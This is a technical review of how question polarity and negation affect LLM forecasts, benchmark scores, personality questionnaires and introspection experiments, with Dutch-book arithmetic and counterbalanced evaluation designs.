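The usual argument that the two probabilities should sum to one comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey (1926) and the statistician Bruno de Finetti (1937), and is based on bets. Someone who puts the chance of the blockade at 35% should be willing to pay 35 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it happens. If the same person puts the chance of no blockade at 88%, they should also be willing to pay 88 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't happen. Together the tickets cost $1.23, but exactly one of them will pay, so the buyer loses 23 cents whether or not there is a blockade.

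If the probabilities sum to less than one, the losing bets go the other way. A forecaster who says 40% and 50% should be willing to sell the two tickets for a total of 90 cents, and will then have to pay out $1. In general:

guaranteed loss = |P(A) + P(not A) − 1|

The loss is zero only if the two probabilities sum to exactly one. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The argument holds even if nobody places the bets, since they only show that the forecaster is inconsistent in valuing a pair of tickets at $1.23 when the pair is certain to pay $1.

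An 88% chance of no blockade implies a 12% chance of a blockade, so the model has in effect given two forecasts for the same event, 35% and 12%. The inconsistency doesn't show which one is wrong. Half of the 23-point excess over 100%, 11.5 points, measures the lean towards "yes".

### How close people come

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory (1994) holds that people roughly comply when there are only two possibilities. In the theory, each description of an event has a level of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than its negation is:

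P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(not A))

In support theory, the judged probability of A is the support for A divided by the combined support for A and "not A". Swapping the two changes only the numerator, so the two judgments must sum to one. The theory predicts errors when somebody splits an event into parts. When people separately judge the probabilities of death from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the total is higher than the probability they give to death from natural causes, because naming the parts brings more evidence to mind.

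In 1999, Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz reported experimental evidence against the two-way claim. They asked about matters people knew little about, such as whether gasoline or alcohol has the higher freezing point. The average probabilities for the two possibilities summed to less than one. A natural explanation is that people looked for evidence for the possibility in the question, found little, and gave a low probability, without considering that they had equally little evidence for the alternative.

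Words for probabilities show a similar shortfall. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn expressions such as "likely" into a number from 0 to 100, ten times each. They compared the averages with an earlier synthesis of 20 studies of people. The table shows the sums for pairs of opposites:

| Pair | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| impossible / certain | 99.9 | 98 |
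| very unlikely / very likely | 95.7 | 93 |
| unlikely / likely | 95.7 | 85 |
| improbable / probable | 91.3 | 84 |

The models' totals came closer to 100 than people's did because the models tended to give higher numbers to both the positive and the negative words. Petridis and colleagues liken the shortfall to the effect of splitting an event into parts, but that effect raises totals. The shortfall more closely matches the results of Macchi and colleagues.

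A sum below 100 isn't an error here, because "likely" need not be as far above 50 as "unlikely" is below it. It matters, though, when an evaluator converts a model's words into numbers. A model that calls an event "probable" and its negation "improbable" is consistent, but on these averages the converted probabilities would sum to only 91%.

### Measuring the gap in forecasts

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* includes an early test of language models' forecasts. The researchers used 175 pairs of questions and their negations about events after 2024, and took the median of several answers to each question. The two probabilities in a pair should sum to one, but the sum was off by more than 0.2 on 52.6% of the pairs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10.9% for GPT-4.

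The researchers then told the models to write out the opposite question first and answer both together. This lowered the failure rates to 37.1% and 2.9%. However, GPT-4's failure rate on paraphrased questions, which should get the same probability, rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, so the instruction didn't make its forecasts more consistent in general.

A year later, Paleka and colleagues automated the procedure. They took questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles. GPT-4o wrote a negated version of each question. In a separate step, a language model rejected any pair in which the second question wasn't a true negation of the first.

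This check is necessary because forecasting questions have detailed rules for deciding the answer. One of their examples asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars, and its rules also require at least one of them to walk on the surface. If the negated version asked only whether SpaceX would fail to land anyone, both answers could be "no". Since a language model did the checking, some flawed pairs may have remained.

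Paleka and colleagues also replaced the simple gap with a measure based on a market. A bookmaker with fixed prices would lose an unlimited amount to a trader who kept repeating the winning bets, so they imagine one who adjusts prices after each trade. A trader who moves the price of something that turns out true from p to x earns ln x − ln p. Let p be the forecast for the event and r the forecast implied by the negated question, which is one minus the probability of the negation. If the trader moves both prices to a consistent forecast x, the profit is:

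if the event happens: 2 ln x − ln p − ln r

if it doesn't: 2 ln(1 − x) − ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − r)

The trader guarantees the most by choosing the x that makes these equal:

x = √(pr) / (√(pr) + √((1 − p)(1 − r)))

Putting this back into either line gives the arbitrage metric:

guaranteed profit = −2 ln(√(pr) + √((1 − p)(1 − r)))

If the two forecasts agree, the expression in the outer brackets is p + (1 − p), which is one, and the profit is zero. Some other values:

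| Event | Negation | Sum | Arbitrage metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 101% | 0.0001 |
| 50% | 60% | 110% | 0.010 |
| 89% | 1% | 90% | 0.057 |
| 35% | 88% | 123% | 0.079 |

The sums in the second and third rows differ from 100% by the same amount, but the metric is almost six times as high in the third. The two forecasts for the event in that row are 89% and 99%, which imply an 11% and a 1% chance of it not happening. Paleka and colleagues count a pair as a failure if the metric is at least 0.01, roughly the value in the second row. This threshold allows for small random differences but is stricter than the earlier limit of 0.2, so the failure rates in the two papers aren't comparable.

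The table gives failure rates for two of OpenAI's models, with the rates for paraphrases alongside:

| Model | Source of questions | Negation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Forecasting websites | 58% | 56% |
| o1-mini | News articles | 52% | 53% |
| GPT-4o mini | News articles | 43% | 27% |

o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed more than half of the negation pairs, but it failed just as many of the paraphrase pairs. Its forecasts were unstable under any rewording, so these results give little reason to blame the negation. GPT-4o mini failed negation pairs much more often than paraphrases, which suggests that negation caused some additional trouble.

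### One chat or separate chats

Filbry and colleagues tested newer models on 30 sets of questions based on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. Ten were pairs of a question and its negation, ten were pairs of paraphrases, and ten were series of questions that differed only in a threshold, such as whether a share price would fall below $150, $140 and so on. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, reasoned before answering, and Qwen 2.5 32B did not.

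The models broke the rules in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule when each question had its own chat. The rate fell markedly for all three models when the related questions followed one another in a single chat, to 10% of the 30 sets for Gemini and about 3% (one set) for Gemma.

Reasoning therefore didn't prevent inconsistency between chats. On the Taiwan question, Gemma's probabilities came closer to 100% than Qwen's, but Gemini's were further away:

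| Model | Reasoning | Blockade | No blockade | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes, low setting | 35% | 88% | 123% |
| Gemma 4 31B | yes | 15% | 80% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | no | 20% | 90% | 110% |

Measuring the effect of reasoning would require testing the same model, not different models, with reasoning on and off, and using more than one question.

The rates between chats also overstate how serious the problem is. Filbry and colleagues count any deviation from a sum of one, because a bettor could turn even a tiny sure profit into a large one by raising the stakes. All three models fail on Taiwan by that standard, but Gemma's arbitrage metric of 0.004 would pass the test used by Paleka and colleagues. The models also answered at a temperature of 0.7, so some deviations may be random. At least one pair isn't an exact negation. One question is whether Elon Musk will be "removed"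 as chief executive of Tesla before 2027, and the other is whether he will still hold the job on January 1, 2027. If Musk resigned, the answer to both would be "no".

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a stable common basis for their answers across separate chats. That is plausible, but in a single chat, a model that has answered 35% only has to subtract that from 100% to answer the negated question. If the negated question came first and the model answered 88%, the same subtraction would give 12% for the event. Both pairs add up to 100% and would pass the test, but the forecast would depend on which question the evaluator asked first.

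Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a similar effect of asking questions together. They showed 15 models a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked about the next day's return, which they divided into four ranges. The ranges can be combined into seven events and their negations, 14 in all. The models answered each question in a separate session.

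Their measure is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked across all the events. It also equals the smallest amount that each probability must be allowed to move, up or down, for the whole set to become consistent. For the Taiwan pair it would be 0.115, because lowering both probabilities by 11.5 points makes them sum to 100%. With 14 events, the measure also reflects other errors, such as probabilities for two separate ranges that don't add up to the probability of the combined range.

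The average ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better than GPT-OSS-120B. Each model used its provider's default reasoning setting, which may explain some of the differences.

Andrews and Sarkar ran further tests on GPT-OSS-120B. Asking about an event and its negation in the same prompt made the forecasts significantly more consistent, and asking about all 14 events at once removed nearly all of the inconsistency. Randomness wasn't the main cause of the original errors, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five repeats.

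Irrelevant remarks made the forecasts less consistent, in some cases by a factor of ten. Even a remark about having had coffee that morning had a significant effect. One of the most harmful was a note in which the user said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. If a model moves its answer towards 70% whatever the question, the probabilities of an event and its negation can both rise.

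None of these measures records whether the probabilities sum to more than 1 or less than 1, so these studies can't show whether models' tendency to favor yes or no in their verdicts also appears in their forecasts.

### Averaging the two forecasts

An evaluator with two forecasts for the same event can average them and subtract the result from one to get the probability of the event's negation, so the two probabilities always sum to one. Gemini's forecasts of 35% and 12% for a blockade of Taiwan average 23.5%, which leaves 76.5% for no blockade.

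Averaging also tends to reduce error. Researchers often score forecasts by their squared error, (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average of this over many questions is the Brier score, and lower is better. Let p and r be the two forecasts, m their average and y the outcome. Then:

m − y = ((p − y) + (r − y)) / 2

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives:

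(m − y)² = ((p − y)² + (r − y)²) / 2 − (p − r)² / 4

The first term on the right is the average of the two squared errors, which is the expected squared error of picking one of the two forecasts at random. The average of the forecasts has a squared error lower than this by a quarter of the squared gap between them. This is true whatever the outcome, so it also holds in expectation, whatever the real probability of the event.

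The gap for Taiwan is 0.23, so the improvement is 0.23² / 4, or about 0.013:

| Outcome | Error of 35% | Error of 12% | Their average | Error of 23.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 0.423 | 0.774 | 0.598 | 0.585 |
| No blockade | 0.123 | 0.014 | 0.068 | 0.055 |

In both rows, however, one of the original forecasts did better than the average. Averaging protects an evaluator who doesn't know which wording to trust. It beats the affirmative question alone if and only if the negated question's squared error minus the affirmative question's is less than half the squared gap.

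An experiment by Paleka and colleagues suggests that this condition can fail. They built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o mini both a question and its negation, then returned the consistent forecast x from their market formula. This formula also takes an average, but of log-odds, and gives 21% for Taiwan. On the news questions, one round lowered the failure rate on negation pairs from 43% to 33%. Some failures remained because the negated question gets its own negation, which may differ from the original wording. Four nested rounds lowered the rate to 9%.

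But the forecasts got worse. The Brier score rose from 0.185 to 0.204 after one round and was 0.201 after four. If the first round had used a plain average, the formula above would imply a Brier score of at least 0.223 for the negated questions alone, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

Combining each question with a paraphrase instead improved the score to 0.176. So combining forecasts can help, and the negated questions seem to have been the problem. GPT-4o mini may be worse at forecasting whether something won't happen, or the automatically written negations may have been flawed, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

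### Consistent forecasts can still be wrong

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes every negation test, and so does one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow, an example from Andrews and Sarkar. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to be consistent could learn to pass the tests without forecasting any better.

Filbry and colleagues give an example where the correct probabilities are known. They invented four proteins, specified how a measurement varied for each, and asked Gemma 4 31B which protein had produced a particular result. With reasoning off, Gemma gave one protein 64.3%, another 35.7% and the others zero. The correct probabilities for the first two were 96.7% and 3.3%, but checking the sum would not have revealed the error because Gemma's probabilities summed to one. With reasoning on, Gemma got them exactly right.

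Consistency could still be a useful sign of accuracy if more consistent models tend to be more accurate. For negation, the evidence from Paleka and colleagues is mixed. On questions from forecasting websites, the correlation between the arbitrage metric and the Brier score was 0.60, so less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. On the news questions it was −0.36, so less consistent forecasters tended to be somewhat more accurate. Both figures come from at most 15 forecasters, many of them versions of the same models. A check on conditional probabilities was more closely related to accuracy, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. It compares the probability that two events both happen with the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. A forecaster that answered 50% to everything would fail this check, because the product would be 25% instead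 of 50%.

Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship, with a correlation of 0.91 between the models' rankings on consistency and on accuracy. But their measure covers much more than negation, and stock returns may be a special case. The next day's return is so hard to predict that past frequencies are a reasonable forecast, and frequencies automatically sum to one, so a model that relies on them will do well on both consistency and accuracy. The models also differed little in accuracy, with Brier scores ranging only from 0.197 to 0.216, while inconsistency varied by a factor of about 100 between the best and worst models.

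## How one-sided wording changes benchmark scores and rankings

A model that leans towards "yes" does better on a test where "yes" is usually the right answer. How much better depends on the answer key, the list of correct answers. If s is the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes", then:

accuracy = s × (rate correct when the answer is yes) + (1 − s) × (rate correct when it is no)

Suppose model A gets 90% of the "yes" questions right and 70% of the "no" questions, while model B gets 70% and 90%:

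| Share of "yes" in the key | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 77.6% | 82.4% |
| 50% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 62% | 82.4% | 77.6% |

On a balanced answer key, model A answers "yes" 60% of the time and model B 40%, so their biases are equal and opposite. Either model can score almost five points higher than the other, depending on whether the key has more "yes" or "no" answers.

Negating every question swaps "yes" and "no" in the answer key, so if 62% of the correct answers were "yes" before, 38% are afterward. If model A is biased toward the word "yes" regardless of the question's meaning, its accuracy on "yes" items and its accuracy on "no" items stay the same, and model B overtakes it on the same items. But A may instead be biased toward accepting the claim each question is about, and still answer both wordings consistently. In that case its two accuracy rates swap along with the key,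 and its score doesn't change.

The difference between a model's accuracy and the plain average of its two rates is:

(s − 0.5) × (rate correct on "yes" − rate correct on "no")

For A on the 62% key, this is 0.12 × 20, or 2.4 points. A balanced key makes it zero.

### The answer keys of real tests

BoolQ is a set of about 16,000 yes/no questions, mostly taken from Google searches, each with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. Clark, Lee and colleagues (*BoolQ*, 2019) report that "yes" is the correct answer to 62.3% of the training questions and to about 80% of the yes/no questions in two other collections, QuAC and MS MARCO.

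StrategyQA has questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether a microwave could melt a Toyota Prius battery. According to *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021), the researchers gave each question writer a topic and the answer the question should have. They asked for "yes" questions less often as they collected more of them. PubMedQA, which Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) built from the titles and abstracts of biomedical papers, allows the answer "maybe" as well as "yes" and "no".

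| Test | Yes | No | Maybe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, training set | 62.3% | 37.7% | – |
| StrategyQA, test set | 46.1% | 53.9% | – |
| PubMedQA, labeled by experts | 55.2% | 33.8% | 11.0% |
| PubMedQA, labeled automatically | 92.8% | 7.2% | – |

Excluding "maybe" questions, the expert-labeled part of PubMedQA also has 62% "yes" answers. The automatically generated part, which is meant only for training, has 13 times as many "yes" answers as "no" answers. Jin and colleagues created it by turning statements in paper titles into questions. If the original verb had a "not", they removed it from the question and labeled the answer "no". For example, a title saying that livers from older donors "do not have" more of a certain injury became a question about whether they do.

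People tend to ask about things they suspect are true. In a sample of 200 BoolQ questions, the answer was "yes" for 74% of those that asked whether an event had happened. *BinaryVQA* (2023) reports a similar imbalance in tests with questions about images, because question writers usually ask about what is in the image. It warns that a simple model that mostly answers "yes" can beat a more sophisticated one.

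To correct for this, the paper draws many random subsets with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions and averages the scores, which gives roughly the plain average of the two rates. Two models scored 75% and 62.4% this way, about the same as their ordinary accuracy, and the paper concludes that neither has an inherent bias towards "yes". That follows only if the full answer key was clearly unbalanced, because with s close to 0.5 the two scores would match even for a very biased model.

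### Few negations and few audits

Ordinary benchmarks may not expose a model that ignores negation, because many contain relatively little of it. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022) checked eight popular datasets in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*. In seven of them, 0.8% to 16% of sentences contained a negation, compared with 23% to 30% in general English.

Most of the negations also made no difference. Hossain and colleagues called a negation important if removing it would change the correct answer. By this standard, between 45% and 100% of the negations they examined in each of seven datasets were unimportant. In QNLI, where the task is to say whether a text answers a question, about 9% of sentences had a negation and 98% of the negations were unimportant. A model that never noticed the word "not" would lose a fraction of a percentage point there. Yet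 RoBERTa, an older language model, scored 0.92 on QNLI items with unimportant negations and 0.67 on those with important ones. (The score is an F1 average, with a maximum of 1.)

Researchers have published few polarity audits, which run a test in both wordings and compare the scores. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* comes closest to a full audit. It tests both valid and invalid inferences, each with affirmative and negated questions. Its main score is a "competence floor", the lower of a model's two rates. Models A and B both have a floor of 70%, whatever the key, and a model that always says "yes" has a floor of zero. But the benchmark consists of artificial logic problems, so it doesn't show how the rankings on an established test would change.

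Song and colleagues used BoolQ, StrategyQA and PubMedQA, but compared accuracy on "yes" and "no" items rather than negating the questions. They note that some subsets contained very few items with one of the answers, which makes those comparisons unreliable. In Braun's examples, the same change in wording raised accuracy on one dataset and lowered it on another. On a dataset about confidentiality agreements, Mistral Small had wrongly accepted 40 items (48%), so a wording that led it to answer "no" more often raised its accuracy. On one about non-compete clauses, a model had wrongly accepted only nine (2%), and answering "no" more often lowered its accuracy.

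*NegT2IBench* (2026) gave image-grading models each requirement in affirmative and negated form. Qwen3-VL-32B correctly reversed its answer on 77.5% of the requirements, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so on only 40.7%. Scores that depend on an LLM judge can therefore reflect the judge's bias as well as that of the model under test.

### Objects that aren't in the picture

POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't in an image, shows the benefits and limits of a balanced answer key, which has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked six questions about each of 500 photographs, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions for each photograph were about objects that weren't in it. The researchers chose these absent objects in three ways: at random, from the most common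 objects in the collection, or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph.

Three of the five models answered "yes" at least 95% of the time, with accuracy between 50% and 54%. On an unbalanced answer key like QuAC's, the same behavior would have scored about 80%.

The yes rate alone doesn't show why a model says "yes". InstructBLIP's yes rate rose from 55% when questions asked about random absent objects to 69% when they asked about absent objects that fit the scene, so it was partly guessing from context. Li and colleagues compared models' yes/no answers with the captions they wrote for the same images, and found that the two matched. None of the 1,303 objects that InstructBLIP had said were absent appeared in its captions. But they ran this check only on the two models with fairly balanced answers, not the three that said "yes" to nearly everything.

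POPE's main score reintroduces a preference for "yes" despite the balanced key. The F1 score is:

F1 = 2 × (correct yeses) / (2 × (correct yeses) + wrong yeses + wrong noes)

When "yes" is the positive class, F1 doesn't count correct "no" answers. If half the correct answers are "yes", a model that always says "yes" gets an F1 of 67% and one that always says "no" gets zero, although both have 50% accuracy.

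Question polarity can change the F1 ranking of much better models, even when they are perfectly consistent. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) reports results for 17 newer models. On the original labels, InternVL2.5-26B had the highest average F1 at 90.1%, just ahead of Ovis2-8B at 90.0%, although Ovis2-8B was more accurate. If the test had asked whether each object was absent, and neither model had changed its judgment of any image, Ovis2-8B would have led by 90.9% to 88.9%.

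The two models also provide a real example of the reversal between A and B. InternVL2.5-26B was right on 93.5% of "yes" questions and 85.6% of "no" questions, and Ovis2-8B on 86.0% and 94.9%. Putting these rates into the accuracy formula gives:

| Share of "yes" in the key | InternVL2.5-26B | Ovis2-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 88.6% | 91.5% |
| 50% (POPE) | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| 62% | 90.5% | 89.4% |

InternVL2.5-26B moves ahead once "yes" is correct for more than about 56% of the questions. That threshold depends on the labels, and Neuhaus and Hein found many errors in them. Of the questions labeled "yes", 9.3% were mislabeled and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those labeled "no". With corrected labels, the threshold rises to about 67%, and InternVL2.5-26B falls from first place to tenth by F1.

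Label errors can also make a yes rate misleading. Ovis2-8B said "yes" to 45.5% of the original questions, which looks like a lean towards "no" when half the answers in the key are "yes". After Neuhaus and Hein corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous questions, "yes" was correct 43.2% of the time and Ovis2-8B said it 43.8% of the time. InternVL2.5-26B said it 50.7% of the time, so its excess of "yes" answers was larger than it appeared under the original key.

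### Personality questionnaires

Many tests of models' character have no correct answers, so they can't be scored for accuracy. Personality questionnaires mix forward-worded items, where agreement indicates the trait, with reverse-worded items, where disagreement does. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse one. On a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), the scorer subtracts the answer to each reverse item from 6 before averaging.

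A respondent who answers 4 to both statements gets a neuroticism score of 4 on the forward item and 2 on the reverse one. The average is 3, the midpoint, so someone who agrees with everything seems to have an average personality. With only forward items, the same respondent would seem neurotic, just as people who agreed with everything seemed authoritarian on the F-scale.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 50-item questionnaire to three models and compared the results with those of about a million people. They defined "agree bias" as the average score on forward items minus the average on reverse items, after flipping the scores on the reverse items. This bias was close to zero for the average person, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's figure was higher than that of 89% of people.

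A much larger experiment found biases in both directions. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models on personality and attitudes to risk. If F and R are a model's average raw answers to forward and reverse items, and m is the midpoint of the scale, they estimate:

trait = m + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

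The bias is half of Sühr and colleagues' measure and corresponds to the lean, but for a rating scale. The respondent who answered 4 twice has a trait score of 3 and a bias of +1.

People who agree with more of the forward items usually agree with fewer of the reverse ones. In a sample of 20,993 people, the correlation between average agreement with the two kinds of item ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five main personality traits. Among the models it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, so the models that agreed more with one kind of item also agreed more with the other. Meyer and colleagues calculate that bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people.

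These percentages describe differences between respondents, not how much bias contributed to any one model's answers, so even small biases would account for most of the variation if all the models had nearly the same personality. But individual models' biases were often large, and five models gave the same number for every item. Across the questionnaires and tasks that allowed the comparison, the average size of the bias was 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for commercial ones, compared with 0.09 for the average human respondent.

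The correlations barely changed when Meyer and colleagues left out the reverse items that contained a negation, so misread negations don't seem to be the cause. A general tendency to agree doesn't explain the results either, since some models tended to disagree.

The bias can also make a bad questionnaire look reliable. Psychologists often use a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, for which values near 1 are best, to check whether answers to different items correlate. When nearly all the items pointed the same way, the models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which would normally be a sign of a real trait. When the items were balanced, the answers hardly correlated.

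Reversing items can also change biases other than simple agreement. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that GPT-4's shift towards flattering answers fell from 0.81 points to 0.38 when all the items were reversed. Reversal shouldn't weaken a preference for flattering answers, so the direction of the wording seems to have contributed to the shift. But wording all the items positively had no significant effect, which a general tendency to agree wouldn't predict.

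### Tests written by models

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, used language models to write large numbers of test questions about traits such as a desire for power. In many of these tests, a model reads a statement and says whether it is something the model would say. For half of the statements, "yes" shows the trait, and for the other half, "no" does. The score is the share of answers that show the trait:

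trait score = (share of "yes" on the first half + share of "no" on the second half) / 2

A model that always says "yes" scores 50%. If "yes" had always shown a desire for power, it would have scored 100%.

A score of 50% is still ambiguous, because a model that says "yes" to everything gets the same result as one that is evenly divided. The statements in the half where "yes" counts toward the score also aren't exact negations of those in the half where "no" does, so a model could reasonably reject both "I want more influence over people" and "I would be happy with no influence at all". Reporting the two halves separately would at least show whether a model with a middling score gave the same answer to almost every question.

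### Whether a model noticed or just said yes

The problem takes a more unusual form in experiments on introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal states. In Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers find the activation pattern for a concept, add it to the model's activations during a conversation, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought. A "yes" could mean that the model noticed something, but the injection might also make it say "yes" to any question.

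Trials without an injection can't rule out this side effect, because only an injection would cause it. Lindsey therefore repeated the injections with unrelated questions to which Claude Opus 4.1 normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

A reply, *Introspection or confusion?*, argues that counting answers can miss the side effect. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "no") are −2 for the introspection question and −8 for the control. An injection that adds 3 to both brings them to +1 and −5, so the model's answer changes to "yes" on the first question but stays "no" on the second. The reply found that the log-odds of "yes" rose for both questions as the injections became stronger.

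In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) measured the log-odds of "yes" directly in Llama 3.1 8B, both for the question about injected thoughts and for questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Across 40 combinations of injection layer and strength, the log-odds for the two kinds of question shifted by almost exactly the same amount, with a correlation of 0.999. This model's "yes" answers are therefore no evidence of introspection. The result may not apply to much larger models such as Claude Opus 4.1, but Lindsey's count of answers is too coarse to rule out a similar shift there.

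Control questions with obvious answers are especially poor at detecting a bias toward "yes" when the measure is probability. A shift in log-odds that raises the chance of "yes" from 50% to 95% would raise it from 0.01% to only 0.2%. In Huang's moral dilemmas, bias likewise changed few decisions when a model was already sure. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), injections moved the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2% on questions with obvious answers, but by up to 25.8% on questions that the model often got wrong. The largest shift on an introspection question was 39.1%, but in several conditions the questions that the model often got wrong showed larger shifts than the introspection questions did.

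Questions that closely resemble the introspection prompt make better controls. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found little sign of a general preference for "yes" in two large open models. But at many layers, Qwen3 235B said "yes" as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at one of the layers where the two rates differed, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and said in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so they conclude that there is some real detection at these layers. They chose the layers partly because the model rarely said "yes" there to the question about another model, which makes the comparison somewhat favorable to that conclusion.

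Asking the model to name the concept is a harder test, since a model can't find the right word just by favoring "yes". But injecting a concept also makes a model more likely to mention it, so a correct name doesn't prove detection either. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, the answer was "apple" 75% of the time.

Another check would be to ask a flip pair, with one question about whether there is an injected thought and another about whether the model's processing is free of injected thoughts. If an injection only makes the model say "yes", it should do so for both questions. If the model detects the injection, its answer to the second should move towards "no". One prompt in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) instead replaces "yes" and "no" with numbers, using 1 for no injection and 2 for an injection. This removes the effect of a preference for "yes", but a preference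 for "2" could have the same effect unless the researchers also swap the numbers.

Hahami and colleagues avoid the problem by always injecting a concept into one of several sentences and asking the model which one. They move the injection through every position, so a preference for a particular number cancels out. With five sentences, Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly about 88% of the time at the best layer and strength, compared with 20% by chance. Its average accuracy across all layers and strengths was much lower. With ten sentences, it was right 16.8% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When it had to say which of two sentences had the stronger injection, it was right 44.1% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

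## Counterbalancing and other corrections

Counterbalancing means presenting each irrelevant feature of a question equally often in each form, for example by moving an injected thought through every position. The model may still prefer one number or word, but that preference raises the total as often as it lowers it. Other remedies keep the questions as they are and adjust the scores afterwards. Each remedy addresses only some causes of contradictory answers.

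### Balancing the questions

The easiest remedy is a balanced answer key, in which "yes" and "no" are correct equally often. This stops a preference for "yes" from raising a model's score, but the model still makes the errors that the preference causes. Balancing also can't help an evaluator who wants to know what share of a set of texts is toxic, because the correct number of "yes" answers is unknown.

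An evaluator can also randomly assign half of the items to the affirmative question and the other half to the negated one. A judge that favors "no" will then report too few toxic texts in the affirmative half and too many in the negated half. Psychologists balance personality questionnaires in a similar way, but *Measuring single constructs by single items* warns that this is unlikely to remove acquiescence completely. Complete removal would require that both kinds of item attract the same amount of agreement and that negation not affect how acquiescence works. Splitting the items also can't show which verdicts depended on the wording, because no item gets both questions.

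Asking about every item in both wordings, in separate sessions, does show this. It also cancels more than one kind of preference in the total. If "yes" always comes first, a preference for the word "yes", for the first option or for the affirmative verdict will favor "toxic" under one wording and "non-toxic" under the other. The designs further down the table mainly help identify which preference is responsible.

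| Design | What it adds | What it leaves | Calls per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced answer key | A preference for one word earns no points | The errors it causes | 1 |
| Half the items in each polarity | Preferences cancel in the total | Contradictions stay hidden | 1 |
| Every item in both polarities | Contradictions become visible | Their cause is unclear | 2 |
| Polarity crossed with option order | Separates position from word | Word and verdict still coincide | 4 |
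| Letters with swapped meanings, crossed with both | Separates word from verdict | Errors in translating a verdict into a letter | 8 |
| Choice between two full statements, in both orders | No "yes" or "no", and position cancels | A preference for the affirmative statement | 2 |
| Free text, transcribed by a second model | No answer options at all | Evasive answers and the transcriber's errors | 2 |

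A test might ask the respondent to choose between "The text is toxic" and "The text is not toxic". This format is simple, but the respondent sees both wordings at once, so the test doesn't measure whether its answers would agree if it saw each wording in a separate session. Free-text answers worked well in Huang's moral dilemmas, where two transcribers almost always agreed, although the instructions required a decision.

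None of the designs that use negated questions fixes negation blindness, so an evaluator should try some items with obvious answers before relying on any of these designs.

### A design for 200 texts

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how many of 200 texts a judge considers toxic. Crossing polarity with option order gives four cells. With one call per text in each cell, the test takes 800 calls, each in a new session. The results might be:

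| Question | First option | "Yes" answers | "Toxic" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this text toxic? | yes | 104 | 104 |
| Is this text toxic? | no | 112 | 112 |
| Is this text non-toxic? | yes | 72 | 128 |
| Is this text non-toxic? | no | 80 | 120 |

The best estimate of the judge's overall stance is the average across the cells:

toxic share = (104 + 112 + 128 + 120) / 800 = 58%

On Huang's scale from −1 to +1, this is z = 2 × 0.58 − 1 = +0.16. The bias is the toxic share when "yes" means toxic minus the share when "no" does:

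b (yes first) = 0.52 − 0.64 = −0.12

b (no first) = 0.56 − 0.60 = −0.04

word = (−0.12 − 0.04) / 2 = −0.08

position = (−0.12 + 0.04) / 2 = −0.04

The judge therefore favors the word "no" and, less strongly, whichever option comes last. In this example, either order alone would have given the same 58%.

To get a confidence interval, the evaluator draws 200 texts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps all four answers for each text together. They recalculate the estimates, repeat the procedure several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

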